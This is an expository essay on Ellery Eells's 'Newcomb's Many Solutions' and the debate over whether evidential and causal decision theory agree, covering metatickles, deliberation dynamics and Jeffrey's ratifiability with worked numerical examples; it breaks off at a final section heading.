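# Eells's "Newcomb's Many Solutions" and whether evidential and causal decision theory agree

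## Newcomb's problem and the three analyses Eells examined in 1984

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers usually take it to show that two theories of rational choice can recommend different acts. Evidential decision theory is the rule that one should do the act whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory is the rule that one should do the act expected to bring about the best results. The two rules usually pick the same act, since an act is normally good news because of what it brings about.

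Ellery Eells, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubted that the conflict was real. In a 1982 book and several articles from around the same time, he argued that agents who know their own beliefs and desires will reach the causal answer by evidential reasoning. "Newcomb's Many Solutions", published in *Theory and Decision* in 1984, is part of that project and assesses three earlier analyses of the puzzle, by Isaac Levi, Terence Horgan and Henry Kyburg.

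### The boxes and the two rules

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if it was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs as follows.

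| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning it has the better outcome in every state. Nozick sharpened the point by imagining a bystander who can see into the opaque box from behind. If the bystander wishes the agent well, they must hope that the agent takes both boxes, whatever they see inside.

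He also sharpened the opposite argument by adding details, which Craig (1987) recounts in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*. Everyone who took one box in the past got the million, everyone who reasoned their way to both boxes left with $1,000, and an agent about to take both should accept that a bet on getting only $1,000 is a good one.

Both rules multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains that the rules differ over which probability to use. If M is the state in which the million is in the opaque box, the evidential rule uses P(M | act), the probability of M given that the agent performs the act. The causal rule uses plain P(M), because nothing the agent does now can add or remove the money.

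Suppose the predictor is right 9 times in 10, whichever choice the agent makes. The evidential values are then:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An evidential reasoner takes one box because its expected value is much higher, and would do the same with a far less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is *a*, the expected value is $1,000,000 × *a* for one box and $1,000,000 × (1 − *a*) + $1,000 for both. One box has the higher expected value whenever *a* is above 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

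Let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Under the causal rule, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the causal reasoner takes both without having to estimate *p*. Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxing is evidence that the box is full, but deny that this evidence is a reason to one-box.

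### Smoking, genes and common causes

Predictors of this kind are rare, and much of the literature uses medical cases instead. The best known comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that smoking might not cause lung cancer. In this case, a gene both disposes people to smoke and separately gives them cancer, and smoking itself does not cause the cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking but values health far more is deciding whether to smoke.

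In an invented example, half the population carries the gene, and 80% of carriers smoke, compared with 20% of non-carriers. Half of carriers and 1% of non-carriers get cancer, whether or not they smoke. About 40% of smokers therefore get cancer, but only about 11% of abstainers. If smoking is worth 1 unit of pleasure and cancer is worth −100, the evidential value of smoking is about −39 and that of abstaining is about −11, so the evidential rule seems to favour giving up a harmless pleasure. Under the causal rule, the risk of cancer is 25.5% either way, so smoking is better by exactly the 1 unit of pleasure it gives.

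The gene here is a common cause, an earlier condition that produces both the agent's choice and the state correlated with it. It also screens off smoking from cancer. A fact screens off an act from a state if, once the fact is known, the act gives no further evidence about the state. Among carriers the rate of cancer is 50% for both smokers and abstainers, so a person who already has the result of a genetic test learns nothing more about their risk of cancer by smoking. For such a person the two rules agree. Conditional on carrying the gene, smoking is worth −49 and abstaining −50 under both rules. Philosophers call a common cause that screens off its effects from each other a conjunctive fork. Eells and Sober (1986) note in *Common causes and decision theory* that Eells had relied on this pattern in 1982 to defend the evidential rule.

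Nozick's original paper includes a case of this sort. A man knows that his father was one of two people, one of whom had a fatal hereditary disease. The disease also makes those who inherit it intellectually inclined. The man slightly prefers graduate school to a career in baseball. In Craig's version of the table, study is worth 100 if he is healthy and −20 if he is not, while baseball is worth 95 and −25. Choosing baseball would be evidence that his father was the man without the disease, but Nozick called the advice to choose it on that ground "perfectly wild". Few readers have disagreed, since hardly anyone thinks the choice could change what he inherited. Intuitions about Newcomb's boxes are divided, which is why medical cases count so strongly against the evidential rule.

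Jeffrey, in *Decision*, describes the acts in all these problems as "mere symptoms" of conditions that the agent would promote or prevent if they could. The choice of boxes also fits this description, since something about how the agent thinks presumably leads to the choice and gives the predictor a basis for predicting it. But the agent with the boxes has no genetic test to consult, so the question is whether some other knowledge could serve the same purpose.

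### What the 1984 article covers

The title of Eells's "Newcomb's Many Solutions" plays on Levi's "Newcomb's Many Problems" (1975). According to its abstract, the article discusses two versions of the puzzle and then examines three analyses, by Levi (1975), Horgan (1981) and Kyburg (1980). Eells argues that neither Levi nor Horgan offers a genuine solution. He judges Kyburg's analysis correct if it is suitably elaborated and modified.

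Eells examined analyses by Levi, Horgan and Kyburg, which are more closely related than they look. Levi questioned whether the usual statement of the puzzle determines an evidential answer. Horgan tried to show that even a rule based on what would happen if one acted leads to taking one box. Kyburg focused on the conditional probabilities themselves. Changing these could lead an evidential reasoner to take both boxes, the choice on which Eells wanted evidential and causal decision theory to agree.

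### What a reliable predictor's record leaves open

"The predictor is right 9 times in 10" has two readings. It can mean that the predictor correctly foresaw the choices of 9 in 10 people who take one box and 9 in 10 people who take both. The calculation above used that reading. It can also mean that 9 in 10 one-box predictions and 9 in 10 two-box predictions come true. Levi pointed out that the second reading can be true when the first is not.

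Even when 90% of each kind of prediction comes true, very few one-boxers may find the million. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for only 1 person in 10,000. Among a million players, 100 get a one-box forecast, and 90 of them take one box. The other 999,900 get a two-box forecast, but 10% of them, or 99,990 people, take one box anyway. So 100,080 people take one box, and only 90 of them find the million, for an average of about $899 each. Of the 899,920 who take both boxes, 10 find the million. Including the sure $1,000, two-boxers average about $1,011 each. An evidential reasoner who knows these figures therefore takes both boxes, as the causal rule also recommends.

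In a 1982 note, Levi's main objection to Horgan's case for one-boxing was that Horgan had moved without justification from "the agent will probably take both boxes if the predictor forecasts it" to "the predictor will probably have forecast it if the agent takes both boxes". Levi agreed that one should take only the opaque box if the probabilities of the second kind are high, but he denied that the usual story supplies them. Because he thought neither choice could count as better until somebody specified those probabilities, other writers called him a "no-boxer".

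Horgan conceded the logic. According to Craig, he responded by stipulating what he had meant all along, that almost everyone who took one box got the million, almost everyone who took both got $1,000, and the agent knows this. Richmond Campbell, who edited an anthology on the problem, complained that a puzzle with so much written into it can no longer test principles of choice. Craig thinks Horgan didn't need to stipulate anything because Nozick's original text already gives the past winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, which seems right as a matter of history.

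The loophole also seems narrow. With the same 90% figures, evidential reasoning favors one box again once the predictor forecasts one-boxing for more than about 1 person in 8,900. At 1 in 1,000, taking one box is worth about $8,900 and taking both about $1,100. The two rules avoid conflict only if the predictor makes the same forecast for nearly everyone. Levi's point requires only that the story allow such a predictor, however unlikely, so it holds against a careless telling of the puzzle. It does not apply to the version in which the agent knows how one-boxers and two-boxers have fared, where the two rules disagree.

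### If the prediction could have been different

Horgan accepted the fully specified problem and argued for taking one box. His argument concerns counterfactual conditionals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different, which causal decision theory uses directly. In a 1972 letter, Robert Stalnaker proposed that when evaluating an act, the probability of a state should be the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do this act, the state would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. It leads to two-boxing only if the conditionals hold the past fixed, so that the agent's choice would make no difference to whether the million is there.

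On David Lewis's account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. Similarity is vague, and people usually resolve the vagueness by keeping history as it was up to the moment of A. Some contexts call for a backtracking reading instead, on which the past would have been different had the present been different. For example, one can sensibly say of an unlit match that if it were alight, someone would have struck it.

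Horgan held that Newcomb's problem is such a context. In his view, the worlds that matter most are those in which the predictor remains accurate, even if the past is slightly different. The conditional "if I took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty" is then true. If the predictor is right 9 times in 10, Gibbard and Harper's formula applied to these conditionals gives the evidential figures of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. So Horgan also had a way to make the two kinds of calculation agree, but in favor of taking one box, whereas Eells would have them agree on taking both.

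The argument depends on the backtracking reading, and Horgan offered a reason to prefer it. The agent is almost certain that the predictor is right in the actual world, and can know this without any view about which act they will choose. Worlds in which the predictor errs are therefore almost certainly not actual, so a practical reasoner may ignore them. Horgan thought that two-boxers have no comparable argument for holding the past fixed. They can only repeat that the money is already there or already absent, which assumes the reading in dispute.

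In his 1985 essay "Causation, Decision, and Newcomb's Paradox", Eells objected that Horgan's reasoning is just as circular. He argued that being certain of the predictor's success "independently" of one's choice must mean being certain that the predictor would succeed whichever choice one made, and that this is true only if one has already adopted backtracking. Eells then proposed his own reading, on which the nearest world where the agent takes both boxes can differ from the actual world only in what taking them causes. On that reading, one-boxing would make sense only if the choice could cause the earlier prediction.

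Horgan replied that Eells had mistaken the kind of independence involved. The certainty is independent of the agent's *beliefs* about what they will choose, because the evidence for it, the predictor's record, contains no premise about the coming choice. This independence doesn't involve counterfactuals. Horgan saw Eells's causal reading as another statement of the two-boxer's position, with no deeper argument for it.

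Horgan has the stronger case on circularity, since one can know that a weather forecaster is nearly always right without knowing tomorrow's forecast or tomorrow's weather. But the premise he defends is only about the actual world. Even if the prediction will match the agent's act, it might not have matched had the agent acted otherwise. A two-boxer can accept the predictor's record and still insist that it would not have matched.

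Horgan came to see this difficulty himself. In his 1985 reply to Eells, "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate", now the second essay in Horgan (2017), *Essays on paradoxes*, he called the debate a "hopeless stalemate". A two-boxer can consistently refuse the demand for a defence that makes no use of counterfactuals. His remaining argument was a thought experiment, which thiagovscoelho (2025) quotes at length in *Against Newcomb*. A hungry prisoner is to die tomorrow. The transparent box contains a good meal, and a note that will set the prisoner free replaces the million. Horgan guessed that most two-boxers would "swallow hard and choose one box", then grumble about the meal. Perhaps they would, but a prediction of what frightened people would do is weak evidence about what they ought to do.

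In a later essay he described the problem as a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two standards of rationality conflict. He attributed his preference for taking one box to which regret he would rather live with.

Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much, and supports one-boxing with a different payoff table, taken from John Ferejohn. Its states are "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong". Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. The new table does not help, because a causal reasoner needs states that the act cannot influence, such as the contents of the box. The act does influence whether the prediction is correct, since if the million is in the box, taking both makes the prediction wrong and taking one makes it right.

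Backtracking may also settle less than both sides assumed. John Martin Fischer has argued that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and still keep the dominance argument. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, contends that Fischer's argument is ingenious but fails.

### Which probabilities belong to a deliberating agent

Kyburg's "Acts and Conditional Probabilities" concerns the conditional probabilities that the evidential rule uses. Kyburg was known for a theory in which the probability of a single case comes from a known frequency in a class of similar cases, so much depends on choosing the right class. In the smoking case, a theory like this casts doubt on the 40% risk that made the evidential rule advise against smoking. That figure is a frequency among smokers at large. Someone deciding whether to smoke belongs to that class if they light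 up, but they also belong to narrower ones, such as people who weigh the pleasure against the risk and then act on the result. If smokers and abstainers within the narrower class carry the gene equally often, then 40% is the wrong probability for this agent to use. With the right one, smoking is no longer bad news, and the evidential rule leads to the same act as the causal rule without being changed.

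This argument depends on the frequencies evening out in the narrower class, and narrowing the class does not by itself ensure that they do. A gene might influence deliberation itself, so that careful deliberators who end up smoking are still disproportionately carriers. The worry is greater in Newcomb's problem, since a good predictor is presumably good at predicting what people who deliberate will choose. An analysis of this kind must explain how the common cause affects the choice and what the agent can know about it.

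Eells's work from this period gives such an account. Its central assumption, which Huttegger quotes, is that a common cause leads a rational person to the act by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best. An agent who knows those beliefs and desires would then, in effect, know the result of the genetic test.

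## Eells's argument that self-knowledge leads evidential reasoners to two boxes

Defenders of the evidential rule looked for a substitute for the genetic test in the smoking case that didn't require a laboratory. Suppose the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving. Someone who notices the craving already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds no more. Philosophers call such a feeling a tickle, an introspected sign that reveals the common cause and so screens off the act from the state. In Huttegger's example for Newcomb's problem, the agent's left little finger tickles if the predictor has put in the million and doesn't if the box is empty. An agent who knows this learns nothing more about the money by choosing, so the evidential rule favors taking both boxes.

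But the agent need not have a tickle in either story. A gene could make people smoke without any distinctive feeling, and a predictor could rely on signs that the agent never notices. Eells needed something that every user of decision theory would have, so he proposed the metatickle, the agent's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. The evidential rule takes beliefs and desires as its inputs, so an agent who applies it deliberately must have some access to them.

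### The metatickle argument

Eells gave the argument in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). He assumed that a common cause influences a rational person's choice only through their beliefs and desires. He also assumed that the agent accepts this account of the cause and knows their own beliefs and desires by the time they decide.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes out the steps that follow. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause, A the act and S the state, here the presence of the million. Since C influences the act only through T, the act is equally likely with or without C once T is given:

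P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

Independence of this kind runs in both directions, so for someone who knows T, the act is no evidence about C. The act was evidence about the million only because it was evidence about C. Therefore:

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

The agent who knows T now uses the same probability of the million for both acts, and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead.

A cause could change how a person reasons from their beliefs and desires without changing the beliefs and desires themselves, so the argument needs a further assumption. Eells held that the agent will treat any such influence as negligible. In a passage Khan quotes, he wrote that the influence of whatever made the agent rational, such as training and genetic make-up, "will be overwhelming". This is easy to accept about a gene for cancer but harder to accept about the predictor, who would presumably study how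 people reason about boxes as well as what they want.

An invented example shows how much self-knowledge can matter. Half the people who face the boxes are in state of mind X, which makes them 95% likely to take one box, and the other half are in state Y, which makes them 95% likely to take both. The predictor detects these states well but imperfectly, so the million is present with probability 0.95 for people in X and 0.05 for people in Y. Among people in the same state, those who take one box find the million no more often than those who take both.

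An agent who doesn't know their own state of mind will treat the choice as evidence about it. Taking one box makes X 95% likely, so the probability of the million is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Taking both boxes makes Y 95% likely, and the probability of the million is 0.095. The evidential values before introspection are:

- one box: 0.905 × $1,000,000 = $905,000
- both boxes: 0.095 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $96,000

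After introspection the agent knows which state of mind they are in, and the values change.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows they are in X | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| Agent knows they are in Y | $50,000 | $51,000 |

Discovering that one is in Y is terrible news, but the agent learns this before choosing, and taking one box can no longer improve the news.

### Agents who know less about themselves

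David Lewis, who developed one of the main versions of causal decision theory, granted in a 1981 paper that a Newcomb problem "cannot arise for a fully rational agent", if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected to Eells's argument on the grounds that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act.

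The example above shows how much self-knowledge the argument needs. If an agent is 99% sure of being in X, choosing both boxes would still be a reason to suspect Y, and the probability of the million would fall from about 0.95 to about 0.81. One box is then worth about $950,000 and both about $806,000. With these figures, the evidential rule favors both boxes only when the agent is more than about 99.994% sure of their state of mind, and few people know themselves that well.

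Huttegger replies that every normative theory of choice idealizes. Causal decision theory requires agents to assign probabilities to hypotheses about what depends causally on what, which they may also be unable to do. He argues that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that whether real people can follow either one is a separate question. He adds Robert Stalnaker's point that access to one's own beliefs needn't be conscious or articulate. If people can have unconscious beliefs, they can also have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs.

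The reply is fair as a defense of idealization, but it leaves Lewis with an advantage in Newcomb's problem. There the causal rule leads to taking both boxes whatever probability the agent gives to the million being there, so a confused agent can follow it as easily as a clear-headed one. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Eells himself as saying that a decision theory should ideally apply to less sophisticated agents.

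Paul Horwich, who favored taking one box and did not want evidential reasoning to lead to two, also objected to Eells's argument. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985), he rejected the causal theory, partly for its complexity and for what he considered an arbitrary bias about time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in a 1987 book that agents may know that their choice comes from their beliefs and desires without knowing how. For example, they may doubt that they choose by maximizing expected utility.

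Two people could have identical beliefs and desires, but one might choose by calculating and the other by following a hunch. If the predictor can tell them apart, each person's choice gives them evidence about the prediction, however well they know what they believe and want. Eells rules this out by assuming that the common cause has no significant effect on how the agent reasons. He could instead require agents to know their own method of choosing, but then he would have to explain how they get that knowledge.

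The example has a related gap. If people in X examine themselves and then apply the evidential rule, they take both boxes, and X no longer makes taking one box likely. So the 95% figure can describe only people who haven't finished reflecting. Huttegger complains that Eells's basic argument leaves unclear whether the relevant attitudes are the agent's initial ones or those that deliberation produces. Answering him requires a model of deliberation as a process that takes time.

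### Skyrms's model and the undecided agent

The philosopher Brian Skyrms supplied such a model in 1982, and it counted against Eells's argument. In this approach, now called deliberation dynamics, an agent has a probability for each act they might choose, and these probabilities change as the agent thinks. Skyrms's agent shifts probability toward whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. An agent who notices that they are leaning toward taking one box has some evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so they recalculate the evidential values and may shift again.

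Which act the agent settles on depends largely on the gap between the probability of the million given one box and its probability given both. If the gap never changed, one box would keep its higher value and the agent would settle on it. Skyrms tested Eells's idea more fairly by letting the gap shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. The reasoning is that people who have almost made up their minds already know almost everything about their attitudes that they could learn from the act.

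With the usual sums of money, the two acts have equal value when the gap is 0.001, which Khan calculates by dividing the extra $1,000 by the $1,000,000 at stake in the opaque box. Taking one box looks better if the gap is larger, and taking both looks better if it is smaller.

Suppose the gap is 0.81 when the agent is evenly undecided, as in the earlier example before introspection. Let *x* be the agent's probability of taking both boxes, and let the gap shrink in proportion to *x*(1 − *x*). The gap then equals 0.001 when *x* is about 0.03% or about 99.97%. An agent who starts between these values drifts toward one box until *x* falls to 0.03%. If *x* fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and *x* would rise again. Skyrms wrote that an agent in this position is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who starts out more than 99.97% sure of taking both boxes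 ends up certain of taking them.

The agent in the model does gain the kind of self-knowledge Eells described, but only by becoming nearly certain of one-boxing. That self-knowledge is just strong enough to stop them from becoming fully certain, and it comes too late to lead them to two-box. According to Huttegger, both acts are permissible when deliberation stalls this way. The causal rule permits only two-boxing, and an agent who deliberates in the same way using causal values moves directly to it.

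### Eells's appeal to urgency

Eells replied in "Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation" (1984), which also contains his answer to Horwich. The agent he describes calculates, forms a tentative inclination, recalculates in light of it, and repeats this until the probabilities settle. Because the agent monitors the whole process, they learn how their attitudes are producing the choice, which is what Horwich said they might not know.

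To deal with the stall, Eells dropped Skyrms's rule that the agent always shifts probability toward the act with the higher current value, and took into account the agent's sense of urgency. As the time for action approaches, someone who wants to reach a decision avoids remaining undecided, so by the moment of choice the probability of taking both boxes should be very close to 0 or 1. At either extreme, the act gives almost no new evidence about the million, and Eells argued that the evidential agent will then take both boxes.

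Huttegger objects first that how urgently someone wants to decide is not part of their preferences among the outcomes of taking one box or two, so Eells has in effect proposed a new theory of deliberation instead of showing that the evidential rule agrees with the causal one. He also objects that it is unclear why urgency should lead the agent to take both boxes. This second objection seems more damaging. In the numerical version of Skyrms's model, the stalled agent is 99.97% of the way to one-boxing, so the nearest way out of indecision is to take one box. To reach two-boxing gradually, the agent would have to pass through almost the whole range in which one box looks better. Eells's agent could avoid that range only by jumping across it, and impatience alone doesn't explain why the agent would jump toward two-boxing.

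### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for how the probabilities of acts change but treats the gap differently. Skyrms had tied self-knowledge to certainty about the act. But people can learn a great deal about their own beliefs and desires while still undecided, so Huttegger makes the gap close as deliberation goes on, whatever the agent is currently inclined to do. The probability of the million given taking one box and its probability given taking both converge, and they remain equal once they meet.

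An agent in this model may at first drift toward one box, as Skyrms's agent does. Suppose the gap starts at 0.81 and each round of reflection halves it. After nine rounds the gap is about 0.0016 and taking one box still looks better. After ten it is about 0.0008, taking both looks better, and the drift reverses. At some point in between, the two acts have equal value. Skyrms's agent stops there because equal values give no reason to shift. Huttegger's agent continues because the choice is still some evidence about the million, and further reflection might reveal what lies behind it. That seems a reasonable description of a careful thinker, who wouldn't normally stop investigating just because two options were tied for the moment.

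Under these assumptions, almost any starting point leads the agent to become certain that they will take both boxes. Their final probability that the million is there varies between versions of the process, which affects how lucky they feel but not what they do.

The result holds only if the gap closes, and Huttegger accepts that it may not. Deliberation can cycle without producing new information. More importantly, agents may believe that the predictor knows more about how they decide than they can discover themselves. Huttegger says that agents act with "integrity" when their choice depends only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. Agents who think that hidden factors also affect their choice don't regard themselves as acting with integrity, and evidential reasoning may still lead them to take one box.

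The gap only has to become small enough for the drift to reverse. With Newcomb's usual sums, however, it has to become very small. If one-boxing still raises the probability of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point after all possible reflection, the evidential rule favors one box. Whether an agent should expect the gap to become that small depends on the predictor's record. A reflective agent can reasonably set aside a record that comes from unreflective people. But if the record includes people who examined themselves just as thoroughly, and the one-boxers among them still found the million far more often, the agent has good evidence of a factor that introspection misses.

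Huttegger thinks this situation is also uncomfortable for causal decision theorists. They take both boxes regardless, but if hidden factors help determine the choice, they may "choose correctly for the wrong reasons". Sobel made nearly the reverse charge in a 1994 book, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, where he held that even when evidential theory recommends the right act, it does so for the wrong reasons. In his 1986 paper, he had already used a case about buying popcorn to argue that making acts independent of states guarantees the causal answer only when the right act is dominant.

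### Death in Damascus

Khan tested Huttegger's model on a problem with no dominant act. In Death in Damascus, a traveler must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, a reliable predictor, will be waiting in one of the two cities. Survival has a utility of 10, and fleeing reduces the traveler's utility by 1.

| | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler flees | −1 | 9 |
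| Traveler stays | 10 | 0 |

An evidential reasoner who doesn't deliberate in stages stays, since Death will probably be waiting either way and staying avoids the trouble of travelling. For a causal reasoner, leaning toward either option makes the other look better. On one account of causal deliberation, James Joyce's, the traveler settles on a 0.474 probability of fleeing if Death's predictions are 99% reliable.

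Khan finds that Huttegger's evidential traveler usually ends up somewhere else. Fleeing and staying have equal evidential value when the probability of Death in Aleppo given staying and its probability given fleeing add up to 0.9. If the two probabilities move toward each other at the same rate, their sum never changes, so a traveler who starts with a sum above 0.9 stays and one who starts below it flees. When Death is 99% reliable in both cities, the probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, so the traveler stays.

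For deliberation to end at 0.474, the two probabilities would have to change at unequal rates and stop at exactly the right point. Khan considers such an agreement forced. The comparison is demanding, because at 0.474 the causal traveler also regards both acts as equally good, and the case for that exact figure rests on ratifiability, the idea that a choice should still look best once one has made it. In Newcomb's problem, the acts have equal value when the *difference* between the two probabilities is 0.001, so any process that brings the difference to zero must end on the side where taking both boxes looks better, without such tuning.

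## Jeffrey's ratifiability and the cases where agreement fails

Richard Jeffrey gave the evidential rule its best-known form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which used no causal notions. Newcomb's problem later persuaded him that the rule sometimes picks the wrong act. Eells thought the rule could stay as it was, provided that agents knew their own beliefs and desires, but Jeffrey changed it. He proposed that agents should look for an act that seems at least as good as every alternative, supposing they have finally decided to do it. He called such an act ratifiable, and his advice was to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen".

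### Deciding and doing

Sobel states the test formally. Let D(*a*) be the decision to do act *a*. Let V(*b* | D(*a*)) be the evidential value of doing *b*, worked out with the probabilities the agent would have after learning that they had decided on *a*. Then *a* is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative *b*:

V(*a* | D(*a*)) ≥ V(*b* | D(*a*))

The right-hand side describes someone who decides on *a* and then does *b*. The test therefore makes sense only if deciding on an act is a separate event from performing it, and if the agent assigns some chance, however small, to deciding on one act and doing another.

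Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees people's decisions correctly 9 times in 10, and that people's failures to carry out their decisions have nothing to do with the forecast. Then, once the agent has decided, the probability of the million is the same whichever act the agent performs.

| | Then takes one box | Then takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided on one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
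| Has decided on both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

In each row, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, however accurate the predictor is. Someone who has decided on one box would therefore expect to do better by taking both, while someone who has decided on both has no reason to prefer taking only one. So two-boxing is the only ratifiable act.

Both Eells and Jeffrey look for a fact that screens off the act from the prediction. Eells uses self-knowledge, which the agent must actually have, while Jeffrey uses the decision, which the agent only has to suppose. People who know little about their own motives can still ask how things would look once they had decided, and Eells suggested that this may be partly why the approach appealed to Jeffrey. Sobel calls Jeffrey's revision conservative because it adds decisions to the theory but no causal notions.

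### Two prisoners whose slips go together

Jeffrey presented the idea in "The Logic of Decision Defended" (1981), but by the time he finished the second edition of his book in 1983, he no longer believed that it always worked. He wrote there that the rule gives the right answer in "many (alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases. Sobel suspects that Jeffrey added the aside at the last minute. Bas van Fraassen had suggested a case in which the rule gives the wrong answer.

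It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners who think alike must each confess or stay silent, without communicating. The numbers are the first prisoner's years in prison, counted as losses.

| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing dominates silence, but each prisoner treats their own choice as strong evidence of the other's, so the evidential rule favors silence, with an expected utility of about −1 against −4 for confessing. Ratifiability corrects this if slips are independent. A prisoner who has decided to confess expects that the other has too, so slipping into silence would mean 10 years in prison instead of 4.

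In van Fraassen's version, whatever makes one prisoner slip is likely to make the other slip too. Let *s* be the probability that the other prisoner slips if the first one does. For a prisoner who has decided to confess, confessing is worth about −4 and staying silent is worth −10 + 9*s*. Silence is therefore better when *s* is above two-thirds. For a prisoner who has decided to stay silent, silence is worth about −1 and confessing is worth −4*s*, so silence is ratifiable when *s* is above a quarter. Silence is therefore the only ratifiable act when *s* is above two-thirds, but Jeffrey still thought the prisoner should confess.

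Sobel finds the story hard to believe. Changing one's mind doesn't count as a slip, so the cause would have to be something like a stroke or a secret dose of truth serum, and it is odd to expect such things to happen either to both prisoners or to neither. He still accepts that the case is possible, which is enough to refute a general rule.

The case also threatens Eells's argument. Armendt (1988) points out in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* that a slip doesn't come from the agent's beliefs, desires or deliberation, so even full knowledge of these can't screen it off.

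### Whether a rational agent must think slips random

Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober answered in *Common causes and decision theory* that a rational agent should regard the direction of a slip as random with respect to the outcome. They argued that someone who expects their act to match the other prisoner's no matter how they deliberate has no use for a theory of rational choice. Eells and Sober granted that the causal rule may do better when the agent believes that slips enforce the correlation, but only to the extent that the agent shouldn't be applying standards of rational decision.

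Armendt spells out the symmetry this defense needs. For a given act by the other prisoner, the agent must consider themselves as likely to decide on silence but confess by a slip as to decide to confess but stay silent by a slip. Van Fraassen's prisoner thinks that if the other prisoner confesses, their own slips are more likely to be toward confessing than toward silence.

Armendt then objects that only an extreme asymmetry makes deliberation pointless. If the asymmetry is less extreme, the agent's decision still affects what they do. He also doubts that the appropriateness of using decision theory comes in degrees. Even if it does, the evidential rule would fail in problems where using decision theory is largely appropriate.

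An invented example supports his point. Suppose each prisoner slips once in 100 decisions, and they always slip together. Suppose also that the first prisoner knows themselves well enough that their decision gives them no evidence about the other's, and thinks both are equally likely to decide to confess. If that probability is 95%, confessing is worth about −3.8 and silence about −8.2. If it is 99.9%, confessing is worth about −4.0 and silence about −1.8. Silence becomes worth more at about 99.5%, because by then a prisoner who ends up silent has most likely slipped, and the other would have slipped too. Yet this prisoner carries out 99 decisions in 100, so deliberating is plainly worthwhile.

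Eells and Sober could have given a better reply by evaluating decisions instead of acts. In the same example, with the other prisoner almost certain to have decided to confess, deciding to confess is worth about −3.97 and deciding to stay silent about −9.9, and no degree of confidence reverses the order. Wolfgang Schwarz (2014), in *Back to ratificationism?*, gives an independent reason for treating decisions as the real options. Someone considering a journey to Aleppo should count the cost of hiring a horse and the chance of never arriving, and both come with the decision to go. If decisions are the options, the two theories agree in van Fraassen's case, provided that self-knowledge removes the evidence carried by the decision itself.

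### Jeffrey's later positions

Jeffrey himself turned to how probabilities change during deliberation. In a later chapter, *Decision*, he explains that papers of 1988 and 1993 recast ratifiability in these terms while still treating Newcomb problems as genuine decisions. He also presents an urn model there, citing the 1988 paper. In this model, the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast are like two independent draws from the same urn, containing one-box and two-box tickets in an unknown proportion.

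At first every proportion is equally likely. A two-box draw by the agent makes a two-box forecast two-thirds likely, and a one-box draw makes it one-third likely. As deliberation continues, the agent becomes surer of the proportion, so their own draw gives less evidence about the forecast. After *t* steps the gap between the two probabilities is 1/(*t* + 3). After more than 997 steps the gap is below 0.001, so taking both boxes has the higher evidential value.

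The model doesn't determine which tickets the agent comes to expect. If they are one-box tickets, the agent is about 99.9% sure of taking one box when taking both starts to look better. Skyrms's earlier model stalled in much the same position. Jeffrey's urn therefore shows how the agent's preference could change, but gives the agent no way of acting on the new preference.

In *Decision* Jeffrey retreated further from his earlier view and no longer thought Newcomb problems were decision problems at all. He compared them to Escher's staircase, in which every step looks sound but the whole cannot exist. He still covered the topic in his 2004 book, *Subjective Probability*, where a supplement to the discussion of causality deals with smoking, Newcomb's boxes and the prisoners.

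### Sobel's popcorn

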